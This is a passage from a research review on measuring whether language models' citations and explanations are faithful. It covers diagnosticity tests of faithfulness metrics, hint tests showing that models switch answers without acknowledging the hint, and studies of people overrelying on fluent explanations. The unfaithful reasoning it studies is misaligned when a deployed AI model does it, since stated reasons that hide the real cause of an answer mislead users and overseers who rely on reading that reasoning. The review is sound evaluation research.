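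On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method, HST. Each renamed variable interrupts the exact match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. A failure to find a match is therefore weak evidence that a model's text is original. Even a perfect score would show only that a tool can find the source of disguised copies, not that it can find what a model learned from.

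### What the customer could do with a citation

A link to the fee policy would have helped the customer most before she cancelled, because she could have checked the promise herself.

The bank can also make citation scores meaningful more easily than Google can, because the bank's current fee policy determines what it charges, whereas a medical website can be wrong about medicine. If the bank scored every statement about fees against the current policy, instead of whichever page the chatbot cited, supported statements would be correct. It should report the scores for these statements separately, because a chatbot could have an overall precision of 95% and still usually be wrong about refunds.

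Even then, the score would miss omissions. If the chatbot had replied, "You can cancel the transfer online", and linked to a help page that confirms it, recall and precision would both be 100%, but the customer might have cancelled without learning that she would lose the fee. In the health audit, the overviews earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness.

The bank would need more than the link to find out what caused the refund promise. Tracing the promise to training data is rarely possible, since few developers give outsiders access to that data, and the bank couldn't tell from a match what to fix. It would do better to start with its own log of fetched pages. If the cited page isn't among those the model received for that reply, the citation can't be faithful. If it is, the bank still has to change the page and ask again to see whether the answer changes.

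## Testing the explanation metrics themselves

A researcher who gives the chatbot's explanation in section 4 a faithfulness score of 0.8 has no known correct value to check it against, because nobody knows what caused the reply. Chan and colleagues describe this as a paradox because testing a metric requires pairs of explanations in which one is definitely more faithful, but researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. A known-answer test gets around this by fixing the cause in advance and checking whether the metric detects it.

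### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues define the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations. Let $u \succ v$ mean that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ that the metric gives $u$ the better score. Then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Suppose an engineer has ten pairs of explanations and knows which one in each pair is more faithful:

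| | Prefers the right one | Prefers the wrong one | Scores them equally | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Metric A | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Metric B | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 |

Metric A rated the right explanation higher in seven of ten pairs. That is better than chance, but ten pairs are too few to prove much, since random guessing would get seven or more right 17% of the time. Metric B only passes or fails each explanation, and it passed both in eight pairs. Because these ties count as failures, it scores 0.2, which is below chance, even though it never rated the wrong explanation higher. Counting each tie as half a success would raise its score to 0.6. The usual benchmark of 0.5 is therefore fair only for metrics that rarely produce ties.

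Chan and colleagues tested six faithfulness metrics for attributions, which score the importance of each input word. They paired attributions from real methods, such as LIME, with random scores, and assumed that the real ones were nearly always more faithful. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the real attribution the better score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest average diagnosticity, at about 74% to 77%. The worst metric, which checks whether deleting the most important word changes the label, got only 8% to 10%, mainly because one deletion rarely changes a label, so most pairs tied.

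These results probably overstate how well the two best metrics work, because both delete words much as LIME and another of the "faithful" methods do. Random scores are also easy to detect. A metric that can detect them may still fail to distinguish a true reason from a false one that is just as fluent, which is what the bank needs.

### Models with a planted reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, construct harder pairs. They edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital, then ask both copies whether Paris is the capital. Both answer no, for different reasons. "Berlin is the capital of France" is a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but an unfaithful explanation of the second's. For the first copy, a good metric should score this explanation higher than "London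 is the capital of France." The two explanations differ only in the city, so a metric can't use fluency to identify the faithful one.

In the main experiments, the researchers edited a model by stating the new fact in its prompt and telling the model to use it. They also wrote the explanations themselves, to make sure that each one mentioned the planted fact. They used two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and four tasks:

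- fact checks like the one about Paris,
- analogies, in which a model matches Paris to France either because it is the capital or just because it is a city there,
- counting, in which a model that takes a countertop for a fruit and a grape for furniture still finds two fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit, and
- 200 questions that require several steps of reasoning.

The table gives each metric's diagnosticity, first for Qwen and then for Gemma. CC-SHAP appears twice because it can score chains of thought as well as explanations written after an answer.

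| Metric | What it checks | Fact checks | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | If an added word changes the answer, does the explanation mention it? | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | Does the explanation help another model predict the answer? | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | Did the same input words drive the answer and the explanation? | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
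| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | The same | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Early Answering | Does cutting the reasoning short affect the answer? | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler Tokens | Does replacing the reasoning with dots affect it? | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding Mistakes | Does an error in the reasoning affect it? | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
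| Paraphrasing | Does the answer survive a rewording of the reasoning? | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

No metric is significantly better than chance in every test. Paraphrasing is the most consistent, scoring above 0.5 in all eight tests and significantly so in five, but its average is only 0.55, so it still picks the wrong explanation about 45% of the time. No metric is significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, but there are only 200 of them, so even a score of 0.57 could be luck.

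The first two metrics score near zero because their results are yes-or-no and ties count as failures. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the four corruption tests at the bottom of the table into yes-or-no tests, Filler Tokens fell from 0.82 to 0.01 on Qwen's fact checks. The near-zero scores therefore mean that these metrics seldom distinguish between two explanations of one answer. We can infer little from them about the simulatability score that Mayne and colleagues used, which averages over thousands of questions.

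More worryingly, Filler Tokens scored 0.82 for Qwen but 0.28 for Gemma on the same kind of fact check. A team that validated the metric on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would do worse than chance.

The planted answers need checking too. If an edit has worked, the edited model should assign a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other copy's. This was true of nearly all the fact checks but fewer than half of the analogies, perhaps because the planted facts contradicted very well-known ones. CC-SHAP's 0.94 on Gemma's analogies is therefore hard to interpret, since the planted answers it was scored against may be wrong.

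Zaman and Srivastava also repeated the Qwen tests with MEMIT, a method that plants a fact by changing the network's parameters. On fact checks, Filler Tokens fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and Early Answering from 0.75 to 0.48. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of scores on this task and conclude that the choice of editing method makes little difference. But the correlation comes from two metrics that score near zero with either method, and for the other six rows of the table it is about −0.37. Filler Tokens also fell to 0.48 when Qwen wrote its own explanations, so its best result depended on both the editing method and the researchers' wording of the explanations.

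Using larger models did not solve the problem. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen to the 72-billion-parameter version improved Paraphrasing from 0.74 to 0.94 on counting but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies.

Another way to test a metric against a known answer is to compare two whole models when there is outside evidence that one is more faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) did this for several new metrics. One measured how much a model's answers change when its chain of thought is removed. It clearly separated the two models, but ranked them in the opposite order from the outside evidence.

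### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Another weakness of the hint test is that it requires a judgment about whether each chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three automatic classifiers judge the same 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer.

| Classifier | How it decides | Cases it counts as faithful |
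|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Keyword search with a panel | Three language models vote on the cases the search misses | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the 12 models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel (98.9%) and seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%).

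Young traces the disagreement to two meanings of "acknowledge". The keyword search checks whether the reasoning mentions the customer's assumption, while Sonnet judges whether the reasoning presents the answer as depending on it. Suppose the bank's chatbot had reasoned, "The customer assumes she'd get the fee back. Having read section 4, I also conclude that it is refundable." The keyword search would find the assumption and count the reasoning as faithful. Sonnet would probably treat section 4 as the chatbot's stated reason and the assumption as a passing remark, and so count the reasoning as unfaithful.

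Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one suits these cases better. Unless a switch was due to chance, the hint influenced the answer, and reasoning that presents the answer as independently reached misleads the reader even if it mentions the hint. A mention may still be enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present.

The gap was widest for hints that gave a professor's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of these cases as faithful and Sonnet counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the panel method found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Sonnet did. The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of cases, but a classifier that nearly always says yes would agree with Sonnet about that often by chance:

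$$\kappa = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06.$$

Agreement was better for hints about what an automatic grader expects, with a kappa of 0.42. For answer keys hidden in a question's tags, Sonnet applied a looser standard than the keyword search, and counted a vague reference to the "expected format" that the search had missed as an acknowledgement.

Young had no human labels, so his study can't show which classifier makes fewer mistakes. He recommends reporting the range of results from at least two classifiers. This need not be very expensive, since Sonnet judged all 10,276 cases for $49.

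### Opposite verdicts on the same explanation

Metrics can conflict even in tests that don't involve hints. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two metrics to explanations that four models had written for questions from six datasets. In the simpler metric, the model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, then answers the question again using the new version. The original explanation passes if the model's answer changes to match. The other metric averages a similar check with tests of whether the explanation contains enough information to answer questions about it and whether the model detects when important words are missing.

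The two metrics produced opposite results for 50.4% of the explanations, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. Averages ranged from 46% to 53% across the datasets.

Some of this disagreement depends on where Dhaini and colleagues set the pass mark. The first metric gives a score between 0 and 1, and they counted an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset. But making the first metric stricter on every dataset would not make the two metrics agree. On school mathematics problems, an average of 119 explanations per model passed only the first metric and 10 passed only the second, but on questions about cause and blame, the figures were 32 and 70.

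*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared several metrics with human labels of whether a chain of thought was faithful. On a set of logic questions, the highest kappa was 0.30, for Adding Mistakes on GPT-4o's reasoning. Early Answering got −0.11 on Llama 3.1 8B, slightly worse than chance.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the metrics. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that people can't judge faithfulness because nobody understands how billions of parameters combine to produce an answer. An explanation that seems wrong to a reader may be unfaithful, or the model may not reason as a person would. Human labels therefore probably measure plausibility to some extent. They are more convincing when the failure is visible in the text, such as when the reasoning supports one option and the model then chooses another.

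*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), which also used human labels, concludes that metrics fail to detect unfaithful reasoning when models are wrong. The refund reply was wrong, so the bank would need a metric that works in such cases.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank make the more basic objection that these tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. The tests change an input or an explanation and check whether the model's outputs still fit together. In their view, a faithful explanation should pass, but an unfaithful one can pass too, because a model may produce its answer and its explanation through separate processes that happen to give consistent results.

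The rewriting check, for example, can pass an explanation that doesn't give the real cause of an answer. Suppose an engineer changes "section 4 allows refunds within 14 days" to "section 4 forbids refunds", shows the chatbot this new explanation and asks about the fee again. The chatbot replies that the fee is not refundable, so the original explanation passes. But the result shows only that the chatbot's answer follows the text it is shown. The original explanation would have passed even if the customer's wording had caused the original promise.

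Parcalabescu and Frank compared eight of the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. On one task, Llama 2 7B scored 1% on a version of the hint test and 65% on Counterfactual Edits. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 0% on Early Answering, Filler Tokens and Adding Mistakes, and 100% on the hint test and Paraphrasing. GPT-2 got these scores because its answers hardly ever changed. The first three tests treat an unchanged answer as a failure, and the other two treat it as a success.

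Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't alter the question to provoke a different answer. It estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer by running the model on many subsets of the words, does the same for the explanation, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. Suppose the customer's assumption accounts for 0.8 of the refund answer and the fee policy for 0.2. If the shares for the explanation are 0.7 and 0.3, the similarity is 0.99. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, it is

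$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}\,\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.9^2}} \approx 0.35.$$

The low value would be a useful warning that the chatbot had relied on the customer's words for its answer but talked about the policy in its explanation. But Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency, although they consider it a step closer to the model's internal workings. Two different computations could give the same words the same weight.

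Later researchers have tried to test more directly whether what a model writes causes its decision. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a model writes an intermediate result before making a decision, and a fixed rule determines which decision should follow from that result. A refund chatbot, for example, might write "fee type: refundable; days since payment: 5" before promising a refund. The test first counts how often the model's decision follows from its intermediate result. It then changes the result, for instance to "non-refundable", and counts how often the decision changes accordingly. A model that passes the first part but fails the second makes decisions that are consistent with what it wrote but don't depend on it.

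Another test trains the model to forget the content of one reasoning step. If its answer then changes, the knowledge in that step mattered. This answers Parcalabescu and Frank more directly, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that the test covers only knowledge the model has put into words. It would therefore miss an unstated influence such as the customer's assumption. In their paper on hints, Zaman and Srivastava could use the test only where a model gave the same answer with and without its reasoning, which excludes the cases where written reasoning mattered most. The forgetting test's results also conflicted with those from Filler Tokens. Gemma 3 4B did comparatively well on Filler Tokens and poorly on forgetting, while Llama 3 8B did the reverse, though its low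 Filler Tokens scores came largely from empty or garbled reasoning.

Conflicting tests might still measure different aspects of the same property. Sun and colleagues investigated this by training three small models to score higher on one metric and checking whether their scores on the others rose too. They left out hint tests because Young had found that the results were sensitive to the choice of classifier. In 47 of 55 comparisons, training on the forgetting test raised scores on tests that alter the text. Training on one of the four corruption tests raised the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, when chance would give about 72. The metrics therefore have something in common, but they are far from interchangeable. The common element need not be faithfulness, since the models might just have learned to depend more on whatever text comes before their answers.

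Parcalabescu and Frank are right that most of the tests use only outputs. But such a test could still be useful if it reliably identified planted reasons, whatever it measured in theory. Zaman and Srivastava's results are therefore the stronger argument against the current metrics.

### Using a metric anyway

Faithfulness scores are safest to use in comparisons where only one thing changes. The bank could test its chatbot before and after an update, using the same questions, metric and classifier. If acknowledgement of customers' assumptions fell from 70% to 40%, the update would be the likely cause, although the bank should read some of the replies in case only their phrasing had changed. Comparing different models is riskier, even within a single study, as the Filler Tokens results on Qwen and Gemma show. Comparing numbers from separate papers is riskier still. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% on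 the hint test in one paper and 75% in another, and the panel method would have turned the 75% into 95%.

The bank could also run its own known-answer test. Its chatbot already receives facts as text in its prompt, much as Zaman and Srivastava's edited models did. An engineer could write two test versions of a help page that give different reasons why the fee is non-refundable, one citing the receiving bank's charges and the other the cost of currency conversion. The chatbot should refuse a refund in both cases, and the metric should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the page in the prompt. With 400 pairs, a metric that did no better than chance and produced no ties would nearly always score between 0.45 and 0.55, so a score of 0.80 would be good evidence that the metric works on questions like these.

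Success on planted facts may not carry over to the refund promise. A planted fact is a single cause that is easy to put into words, while the promise may have come from the customer's tone, a pattern in the training data or several influences at once. An edited model may also behave differently from a deployed one, for example by containing a planted fact about Berlin alongside all its original information about Paris. Most of the models in these tests were small, and they chose from a few fixed answers instead of writing paragraphs.

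Diagnosticity also tests only whether a metric ranks the better of two explanations higher. A metric could do this every time and still score both near 0.9 when both are poor, so the bank would not know what score to accept.

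## Studies of people who read explanations and documents

The bank could set a minimum score for explanations if it knew the score at which they start to help people. To find out whether explanations help, researchers show people a language model's answers, some right and some wrong, and count how often people accept each kind. A useful explanation should lead people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is called overreliance.

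### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 308 American adults. Each used a fictional assistant called Theta to help answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, and made Theta wrong half the time without telling participants. Theta's replies included an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), three links, both, or neither.

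| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points.

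Whether explanations or sources work better depends on how often the assistant is right. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly about 72% of the time with explanations and 69% with sources. The bank could therefore add explanations and raise customers' average accuracy, but still mislead more of the customers who receive a wrong answer.

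All the links in Kim and colleagues' study led to real pages, most of them accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and had provided links, participants who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

Some explanations contained contradictions that gave readers a reason to doubt the answer. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil came with population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil at roughly half the total. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so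 differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, removing a contradiction without correcting the answer would probably make the explanation more convincing and more harmful.

### Whether older findings hold for language models

Researchers had found overreliance well before chatbots became common. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was correct. The explanations in such studies usually listed the features or rules behind a prediction. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people given these explanations often made no better decisions than people given the prediction alone.

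Fluent explanations from language models have given similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, either about whether students would pass a class or about whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and some also read neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations.

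The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy ($p = 0.44$), but they affected how often people followed the model ($p = 0.03$). Marusich and colleagues had expected the most persuasive explanations to have the largest effect, but the neutral ones produced the clearest increase in following the model. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. This may be why people did not become more accurate when they followed a fairly accurate model more often.

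*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants an AI's answer first and its explanation second, to separate their effects. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also reading the explanation, although their confidence had risen. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could have missed a small benefit from the explanation.

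*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will increase appropriate reliance, even if it doesn't help them spot errors.

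The finding on overreliance has therefore held up fairly well. There is less direct evidence about empty explanations. Kim and colleagues describe older studies in which meaningless explanations still increased trust. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues, in which people saw a language model's responses one at a time and rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as responses with genuine ones. But unfaithful explanations still have content. The closest equivalent to an empty explanation may be a link that does not support the answer.

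In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. The cited pages were relevant for some participants and taken at random from other people's questions for the rest. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%.

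Even the relevant citations could not have been faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because the researchers' software searched for them after the chatbot had written its answer, and participants had no way of knowing this.

In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people representative of American adults. Links increased trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or were broken or invented. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduce overreliance, because Kim and colleagues used good sources and measured whether people accepted an answer, while Li and Aral asked how much people trusted it. Even a bad link can increase trust among people who don't open it, but the people helped by a good link are mostly those who read the page.

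### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of text that a chatbot might show with its answer. For each kind, 25 high school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

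| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest (47.3%) when participants saw only the answer. Showing the chain of thought increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increase false trust.

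They also recommend showing arguments on both sides, which produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. This is promising, but each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards, and the lowest to the chain of thought, the only text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced while working out its answer.

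This preference conflicts with what experiments on models suggest developers should show. Young found signs of a hint far more often in chains of thought than in replies, so the chain of thought is often the better place to look for what influenced the answer. A developer who chose formats by helpfulness ratings would probably replace the chain of thought with something more readable and less informative.

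### Satisfaction and trust questionnaires

Many studies of explanations rely on ratings like these. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, introduced a questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5, including that

- they understand from the explanation how the tool works,
- the explanation has enough detail,
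- it seems complete, and
- it lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to.

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. That feeling is close to plausibility and can be entirely mistaken. The bank's customer might have given the explanation in section 4 the highest rating on all four statements before she lost her 30 euros.

They also recommend a trust questionnaire, with statements such as "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." A high score is desirable only if the tool really is predictable, which the questionnaire does not measure.

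The researchers tried to validate the satisfaction scale by asking 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI which statements were essential, and they dropped one that many found confusing. The remaining statements had a high internal consistency of 0.86 out of 1, which is evidence of reliability rather than validity. In a further test, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

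The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The test therefore suggests that the scale can detect explanations with visible faults, but not that it can detect well-written false ones. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using the scale alongside measures of what users understand and how well they perform. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, a 2025 study, gave participants a German translation of the scale.

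Kim and colleagues' results show that such ratings can be a poor indicator of whether an answer is correct. Participants rated how well Theta's replies justified its answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Replies with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Ratings can also move in the opposite direction from behaviour. Adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised its rating from 2.81 to 3.90, while agreement with it fell by 10 percentage points.

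### Predicting the model and catching its errors

Tests with a correct answer avoid some of these problems. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests simulatability with both people and language models as predictors. Testing people matters because Mayne and colleagues found a benefit only for language models, which may notice different things from a bank customer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, explanations from two models without special training did not help model predictors on open-ended prompts.

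In other tests, people look for a mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers insert an error into a model's reasoning. Participants select the faulty step, or answer that there is no error or that they cannot tell. The researchers measure how often participants notice an error and how often they choose the right step. They also ask how easy the reasoning was to understand and how far participants would rely on it, so they can check whether people catch the most errors in the presentation they find clearest.

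*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a chain of thought mostly followed their agreement with its conclusion, and that people who reported more trust caught fewer errors. Similarly, Palod and colleagues found that participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they considered the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they considered it unhelpful. They were worse at judging whether the answer was correct when they considered the chain of thought helpful (55.8% accuracy, compared with 66.7%). People may have called a text helpful because they already believed the answer, so finding it helpful did not necessarily cause their mistakes.

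The bank could run its own version by giving volunteers a test account and some replies that contain a wrong fee, then counting how many open the fee policy before cancelling a transfer. The bank would learn more from this than from a satisfaction survey, and the volunteers wouldn't lose any money.

### Who reads model cards and labels

Research on model cards has often examined the cards rather than their readers. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ethical guidelines with documentation frameworks, earlier studies and ten model cards, and found that developers emphasise capabilities and reliability but neglect topics such as explainability and fairness. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models on Hugging Face and found that 12 included information on intended use, limits, risks or misuse. Neither result shows whether reading a card helps people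 make better choices between models.

Some researchers have begun asking readers what they need from evaluation reports. The interview guide for *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting test results, includes questions about what practitioners are trying to decide when they look at an evaluation and what information is usually missing. For *Audit Cards* (2025), a related proposal, researchers interviewed ten people and used eight of the interviews. Most of the interviewees whose roles are listed develop evaluations. They are well placed to judge whether a report is technically adequate, but their needs may be quite different from those of a bank's purchasing department or a regulator.

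*MetaGAI* (2026) cites one encouraging study of readers, in which Anamaria Crisan and colleagues (2022) found that interactive model cards helped people understand how a model behaves. A buyer who could type the bank's fee questions into an interactive card might learn more from it than from a published error rate.

In Li and Aral's experiment with members of the general public, everyone saw the same information, but some participants were told that generative AI had produced it and others that it came from a traditional search. The AI label reduced trust on average, although this was the one result whose statistical significance changed in a robustness check. Readers can learn from such a label who or what wrote a text, but it doesn't help them decide which sentence to doubt. Reactions to such disclosures also vary with the audience and the context, according to Nielsen Norman Group's *When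 Should You Disclose AI Use?* (2026).

Another group in the experiment read Google's general account of how its AI search works, including its advantages and disadvantages. This account is closer to a short system card. Reading it had no effect on trust on average, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. The account did not tell them whether the answer they saw was correct, so it reassured them more than it informed them.

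Allison-Hope and Wallace want disclosure to start from what its readers need, which differs by audience. Investors need to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, and civil society groups about effects on people. The two consider information material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of a report's main users. A benchmark result might be material to a customer choosing a model but mean very little to a policymaker.

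Their article promotes draft disclosure recommendations from Partnership on AI, to which both have professional ties. It relies on their experience with sustainability reporting rather than on tests of readers. Still, its argument fits the evidence that the same explanation of AI search affected experienced and inexperienced users differently.

It also creates a problem for scoring. Allison-Hope and Wallace want reports that suit their readers but also cover standard topics, so that readers can compare companies. A common list such as the FMTI's 100 indicators helps more with comparison than with suiting reports to their readers. A score for usefulness would need a separate test for each audience. To test usefulness to buyers, researchers could give them the system cards of two models, one clearly worse at answering questions about fees, and count how many choose the better model.

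### Limits of short paid tasks

Participants in these experiments usually had little to lose. Kim and colleagues paid them $3.75 for a session that typically took 15 minutes, regardless of how many answers were right. In a smaller study, the researchers watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These participants opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the main experiment, and being watched may have made them more careful. A customer with 30 euros at stake might check more often than a paid participant, or less often if in a hurry.

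The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues also used an AI that was wrong half the time. This gives a clear comparison but does not resemble a deployed chatbot. If the bank's chatbot is wrong about fees 3% of the time, customers may reasonably stop checking. An employee who reads its replies every day could learn which questions it answers badly. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each decision whether they had been right, but 20 decisions are too few to show what someone would learn in a year.

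The models are also old. Marusich and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1. Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with newer models' explanations and did not expect very different results, but they did not test the newer ones on people. If better models make fewer visible mistakes, readers will have fewer contradictions to notice.

A more basic limitation is that these experiments mostly varied whether people saw an explanation and in what form, not how faithful it was. Kim and colleagues state that their explanations give reasons why an answer is correct, which may not be the reasons the model produced it. The bank therefore can't use these results to tell whether raising a faithfulness score from 0.6 to 0.8 would help anyone.

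The bank could study this with the two test versions of its help page, which give different reasons for the same refusal. One group of employees would see the explanation that matches the page the chatbot had read, and another would see the explanation that matches the other page. Both groups would try to work out which page to edit to change the chatbot's answer. If the first group did no better, the more faithful explanation would not have helped them, whatever its score.

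## What happens when scores are used to hold developers to account

Suppose the bank's customer reads that the company behind the chatbot's model scored 30 out of 100 for transparency. She now knows that it publishes little, but she can't make it answer her complaint. To hold the company to account, she or someone acting for her would also need

- the right to ask questions and get answers,
- a standard that the company has to meet,
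- a way to check whether its answers are true, and
- a consequence if they are false or the company falls short of the standard.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index sets a standard of 100 indicators, and developers that do poorly face the mild consequence of an embarrassing ranking. But companies can refuse to take part, and the scorers mostly have to accept what companies tell them. Explainability scores are even less useful for holding developers to account, because nobody has agreed what score an explanation must reach.

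### Why information is not enough

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises the assumption that anyone who can see into a system can understand it and therefore govern it. It lists ten ways this assumption can fail. One is that publicity only works on organisations vulnerable to shame. Data brokers, for example, have kept trading in personal information despite repeated calls for openness.

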